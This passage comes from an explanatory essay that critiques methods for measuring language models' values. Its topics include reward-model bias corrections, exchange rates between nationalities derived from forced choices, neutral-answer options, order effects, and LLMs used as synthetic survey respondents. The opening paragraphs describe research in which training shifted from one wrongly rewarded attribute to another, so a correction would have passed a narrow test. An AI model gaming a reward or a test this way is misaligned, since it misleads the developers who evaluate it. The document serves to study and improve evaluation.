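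A correction can succeed and still shift the problem to another attribute. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The researchers conclude that training had moved from one wrongly rewarded attribute to another. Part of the change may be simpler to explain, since deleting a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" shortens the answer and so reduces the penalty. Either way, the correction would have looked successful in a test that measured only length.

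They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. For example, if the test set contains no padded answers, a reward model that rewards padding and one that penalizes it can get identical results. None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

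They recommend testing each correction on answers that the reward model has selected. To get these answers, the developer either trains a model on the corrected scores or generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer does this with at least two starting models, then reports changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This test can only catch changes in attributes that the developer chose to track. Movva and colleagues' method might help find others if developers applied it to pairs of answers from before and after training.

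## Apply the same tests to the values of language models

Researchers also give language models forced choices and treat the choices they make as evidence of what the models value. Some of the claims are alarming, such as that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. These claims depend on the same steps as the human studies, but they are easier to check because an analyst can repeat a question to a model in any order or wording.

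### A utility for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter.

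They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome has its own mean utility μ and variance σ²:

P(pick x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Each outcome gets its own score, as an answer does in a reward model. The analyst considers attributes such as nationality only when comparing the scores.

### The case that the values are real

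If a model chose at random between the outcomes in every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% did. The more capable a model was, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. These models tended to value situations that lead to good outcomes, but not when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The rankings of OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed similar across seven languages, and when the questions contained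 typing errors or the options had different labels. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and don't merely repeat scattered opinions from their training data.

These results rule out random answering, but a model that breaks ties by a consistent rule would also look coherent. Suppose a model doesn't care which country's citizens are saved and always picks the country that comes first in the alphabet. Its picks would contain no cycles, a utility model would fit them perfectly, and typing errors wouldn't change them. More capable models would probably follow such a rule more reliably, so coherence would rise with capability. The results on gambles and open questions are harder to explain this way. They show that models rank outcomes in general, but not that every small gap in the ranking is a preference.

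Mazeika and colleagues interpreted always picking "A" as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always pick A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better after this averaging. Averaging removes tie-breaks that depend on position, but not those that depend on content, like the alphabetical one, because they pick the same option in both orders.

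### How a lean becomes an exchange rate

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different numbers of people from each group, then fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

N is the number of people, a_X says how much utility rises with that number, and b_X is the group's starting level. They left out groups whose utilities didn't fit such a curve closely. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two groups have equal utility. If Japan and the United States have the same slope a, then

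American lives per Japanese life = exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a)

For GPT-4o, the reported rate was roughly ten. Between religions, it was roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Dividing by a small slope can make a slight preference look very large. Suppose b is 0.23 higher for Japan, and the two variances in every pair add up to one. When the two groups are the same size, the model picks the Japanese group Φ(0.23), or 59%, of the time. The exchange rate then depends on the slope, which is how strongly the model responds to group size.

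| Slope a | Picks ten people over one from the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 10 |

The lean towards Japan is the same in every row. In the last row, the rate is ten because the number of people saved hardly affects the model's choices. Interpreting a rate of ten therefore requires knowing how often the model picks ten people over one from the same country. If it nearly always does, a rate of ten implies a strong lean, with the model also nearly always picking the Japanese group when the groups are the same size.

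Even then, the lean could be a tie-break. Suppose a model always saves the larger group and favors Japan only when the numbers are equal, and the analyst tests groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The model ranks 1,000 Japanese people first, then 1,000 Americans, then 100 Japanese people, and so on. Any exchange rate between 1 and 10 reproduces these picks. If the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, the rate is √10, or about 3.2, although this model would never give up a larger group for a smaller one. Testing numbers only 10% apart would narrow the range to between 1 and 1.1.

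The most direct check is to ask the model about pairs near the claimed rate, such as saving five Americans or one Japanese person. If it really values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should usually save the Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure favours pairs with similar fitted utilities, so GPT-4o was probably asked some questions like this. Its answers would be better evidence than the rate itself.

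If the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate. Suppose the utility of saving N people is ln N for Japan and 0.8 ln N for the United States. One Japanese life then equals one American life, but 1,000 Japanese lives equal about 5,600 American ones, and a million equal about 32 million. Anyone who reports a rate from such curves has to say which numbers it applies to and whether the choices given to the model included numbers that large.

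A stable preference between nationalities may also reflect something other than nationality. News that people in some country were saved from a disease implies that they caught it, and a model may associate countries with different levels of wealth or health care, so its choices may depend on guesses about what the profile leaves out. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which examines models' picks in domains such as names, numbers and cities, reports strong correlations among the features that might explain those picks, so a regression may give weight to the wrong feature. The prompt about states of the world also doesn't state that choosing one group means letting the other die. An analyst making a claim about sacrificing people could spell out what happens to both groups under each option.

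### Offering the model a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities depended on the lack of a neutral answer. GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries, with every pair presented in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so all the countries got the same score.

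The result resembles that of the scholarship survey, which had no button for equal treatment. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so they didn't recalculate the rate of ten. But their result shows the ranking of countries can come from forcing a choice.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally in general. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny preferring some nationalities when asked directly. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and "no preference" may be one of them. A control could offer the same neutral answer in a choice between one life and 1,000. If the model still chose "no preference", that answer would be a way to avoid the question rather than evidence that it values people equally.

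In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Each model gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers then checked whether the ranking from the remaining answers matched the values that the models favoured in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

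| Where neutral answers were allowed | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions only | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Both | Near zero or negative for many models |

The match is a rank correlation, in which 1 means identical rankings. A researcher could report that a model acts on its stated values or that it doesn't, depending on where the survey allows neutral answers. But the third row is weak evidence of inconsistency, because Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values. Some models gave almost only neutral answers, so their rankings are based on a few unusual answers.

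How often models avoid choosing either side also depends on the prompt's wording. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could choose a compromise or a reframed solution instead of either side of a dilemma. All 12 did so less often when the prompt was neutral than when it told them to consider feasibility and resolving the conflict. A high rate of neutral answers therefore needs as much scrutiny as a strong preference.

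### Changing the order and the wording

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another task, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. However, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers 22 models, reports only marginal differences when models could reason first.

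The result hardest to reconcile with stable values comes from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, when each act violated a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or not hurting people physically. They grouped the acts by severity into six sets and presented each set to each model in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices.

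In 36 of the 60, some ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. The model gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only eight. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

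When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a coherent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking did not match its ranking from any individual set.

Suppose, for example, that being listed first adds 2 to the log odds of a pick, while the content of the better option adds only 0.2. The model picks that option 90% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. Averages like this can form a coherent ranking even though position decides most answers. Averaging over orders is still a sensible way to estimate the effect of content, but the analyst should also report the results for each order so that readers can see how weak that effect is.

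The two teams' findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes as different as a free kayak and an asteroid impact. Wasson and colleagues matched acts by severity, which makes close calls more likely, and read the models' first-word probabilities without letting them reason. GPT-5.2, the most stable of the five models, gave the same result in both orders for three of six sets. Models may therefore rank very different outcomes firmly but lean only slightly between similar ones, such as those compared in exchange rates between nationalities.

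Changing a question's type is a stricter test than rewording it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a single dollar value for each flight, flat or hotel room can explain a model's answers to several types of question about a person's preferences, and finds that it can't. If the person's preferences can be expressed in dollars at all, at least one type of question must give wrong values. Even consistent answers could have given wrong values.

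### Moral Machine questions for models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) applied the self-driving car dilemmas to four models. GPT-3.5's three largest AMCEs were for saving more people, humans over pets, and women over men. Among human visitors, the preference for women was small and probably mostly a tie-break. A tie-break may get a much larger weight in a model than in a crowd, because one model can break every tie the same way, while different people's tie-breaks partly cancel out.

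Models can also decline to choose without being offered a button. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly chose one of the two cases in about 95% of scenarios, and Llama 2 in about 80%. Weights based only on clear choices leave out the scenarios in which a model may have objected to choosing. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a prompt stating that the experiment is hypothetical and that "No one is actually harmed." This may produce more answers, but it makes them weaker evidence of what a model would do if someone could be harmed.

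Other studies vary the language or the wording. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) counts a model as inconsistent if its preferences change with the language of the question. For the related trolley problem, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares "Answer only with Yes or No" with a version that puts "No" first. It also includes a prompt that describes the dilemma without naming it, because the famous name may trigger a trained response.

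Using the human results as a standard also means that a model can score worse for lacking a bias that people disown. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures alignment as the distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones. Suppose one model matches people on everything except social status, which it ignores, so its distance is 35 points. A second model matches people on everything except the number of lives, where its AMCE is 26 instead of 51, so its distance is 25. The second model counts as better aligned, even though most people say that cars should ignore status and save more lives.

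### What it would mean for a model to hold a preference

A respondent in the scholarship survey who thinks sex should make no difference, and would say so if she could, does not prefer women even if she picks them when forced to choose. A model's pick and its neutral answer are both products of training, and there is no obvious reason to treat either as sincere. Analysts can more usefully test whether the fitted utilities predict what the model does in tasks that don't ask for its preferences, and they can do this without settling whether a model wants things the way a person does. If the utilities predict only its choices of "A" or "B", they describe how it answers a questionnaire.

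Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the description. This is only partial evidence that the utilities reflect the model's values, because any consistent rule for choosing, including a tie-break, needs some internal basis. The evidence would be stronger if changing that activity also changed the model's behaviour in unrelated tasks.

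Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such behaviour. They first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. AI judges compared a text written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

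| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to try hard, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The last three rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed the difference. The result in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. Held-out accuracy, the usual evidence that fitted utilities are sound, therefore did not indicate whether the models would work harder for what they had picked.

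However, a person might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both, and developers train models to do good work whatever the topic. The experiment shows only that the utilities don't act as incentives for writing, so they may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' donation advice and refusals were consistent with their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

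Advice is also where unequal values would do the most harm. A researcher could ask a model to divide an aid budget or order a waiting list, with nationalities swapped at random between otherwise identical cases. A model that valued one Japanese life at ten American ones should give very different answers after the swap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another comparison, which uses a set of standard choice tasks to check whether the preferences inferred from them match those inferred from how models play strategic games.

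### Models as stand-ins for human respondents

Some researchers use language models to imitate people's preferences, since synthetic respondents are cheap and don't get tired. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published conjoint studies with 13 set-ups, using five fairly cheap models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each synthetic respondent received a real respondent's demographic details and saw the same profiles.

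| What they compared with the human data | Result |
|---|---|
| How common each attribute level was among chosen profiles | Every model passed in every set-up |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually at or above the 70% agreement required |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often wrong by more than five points |
| Effects within subgroups | Less accurate than the overall effects |
| Choices of individual people | No model passed |

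The first test is too easy to mean much. Suppose people choose profiles with one level of a two-level attribute 60% of the time, while a synthetic respondent chooses at random. On the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, the two differ by 0.07. The limit for passing was 0.3, so the synthetic respondent would pass.

The errors in size matter more. The median AMCE in a review of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments is five points, so an error of five points can double a typical effect or erase it. In a study of climate agreements, the models got the directions of the effects right but the sizes badly wrong. Estimates also differed between models by more than sampling error would explain, so a researcher could change the findings by changing the model. The models' true performance may be worse than measured, since their training data may have included accounts of the published results.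 More capable models might do better, but the researchers left out the most advanced ones, partly because of their cost.

These errors also bear on Mazeika and colleagues' proposal to correct unwanted values by retraining a model to match a citizens' assembly. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate six citizens for each question, with profiles based on American census data, and each citizen had to vote for one of two outcomes. After retraining, a smaller model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. This shows that developers can change a model's picks, but the new picks copy those of simulated citizens who also had no way to abstain.
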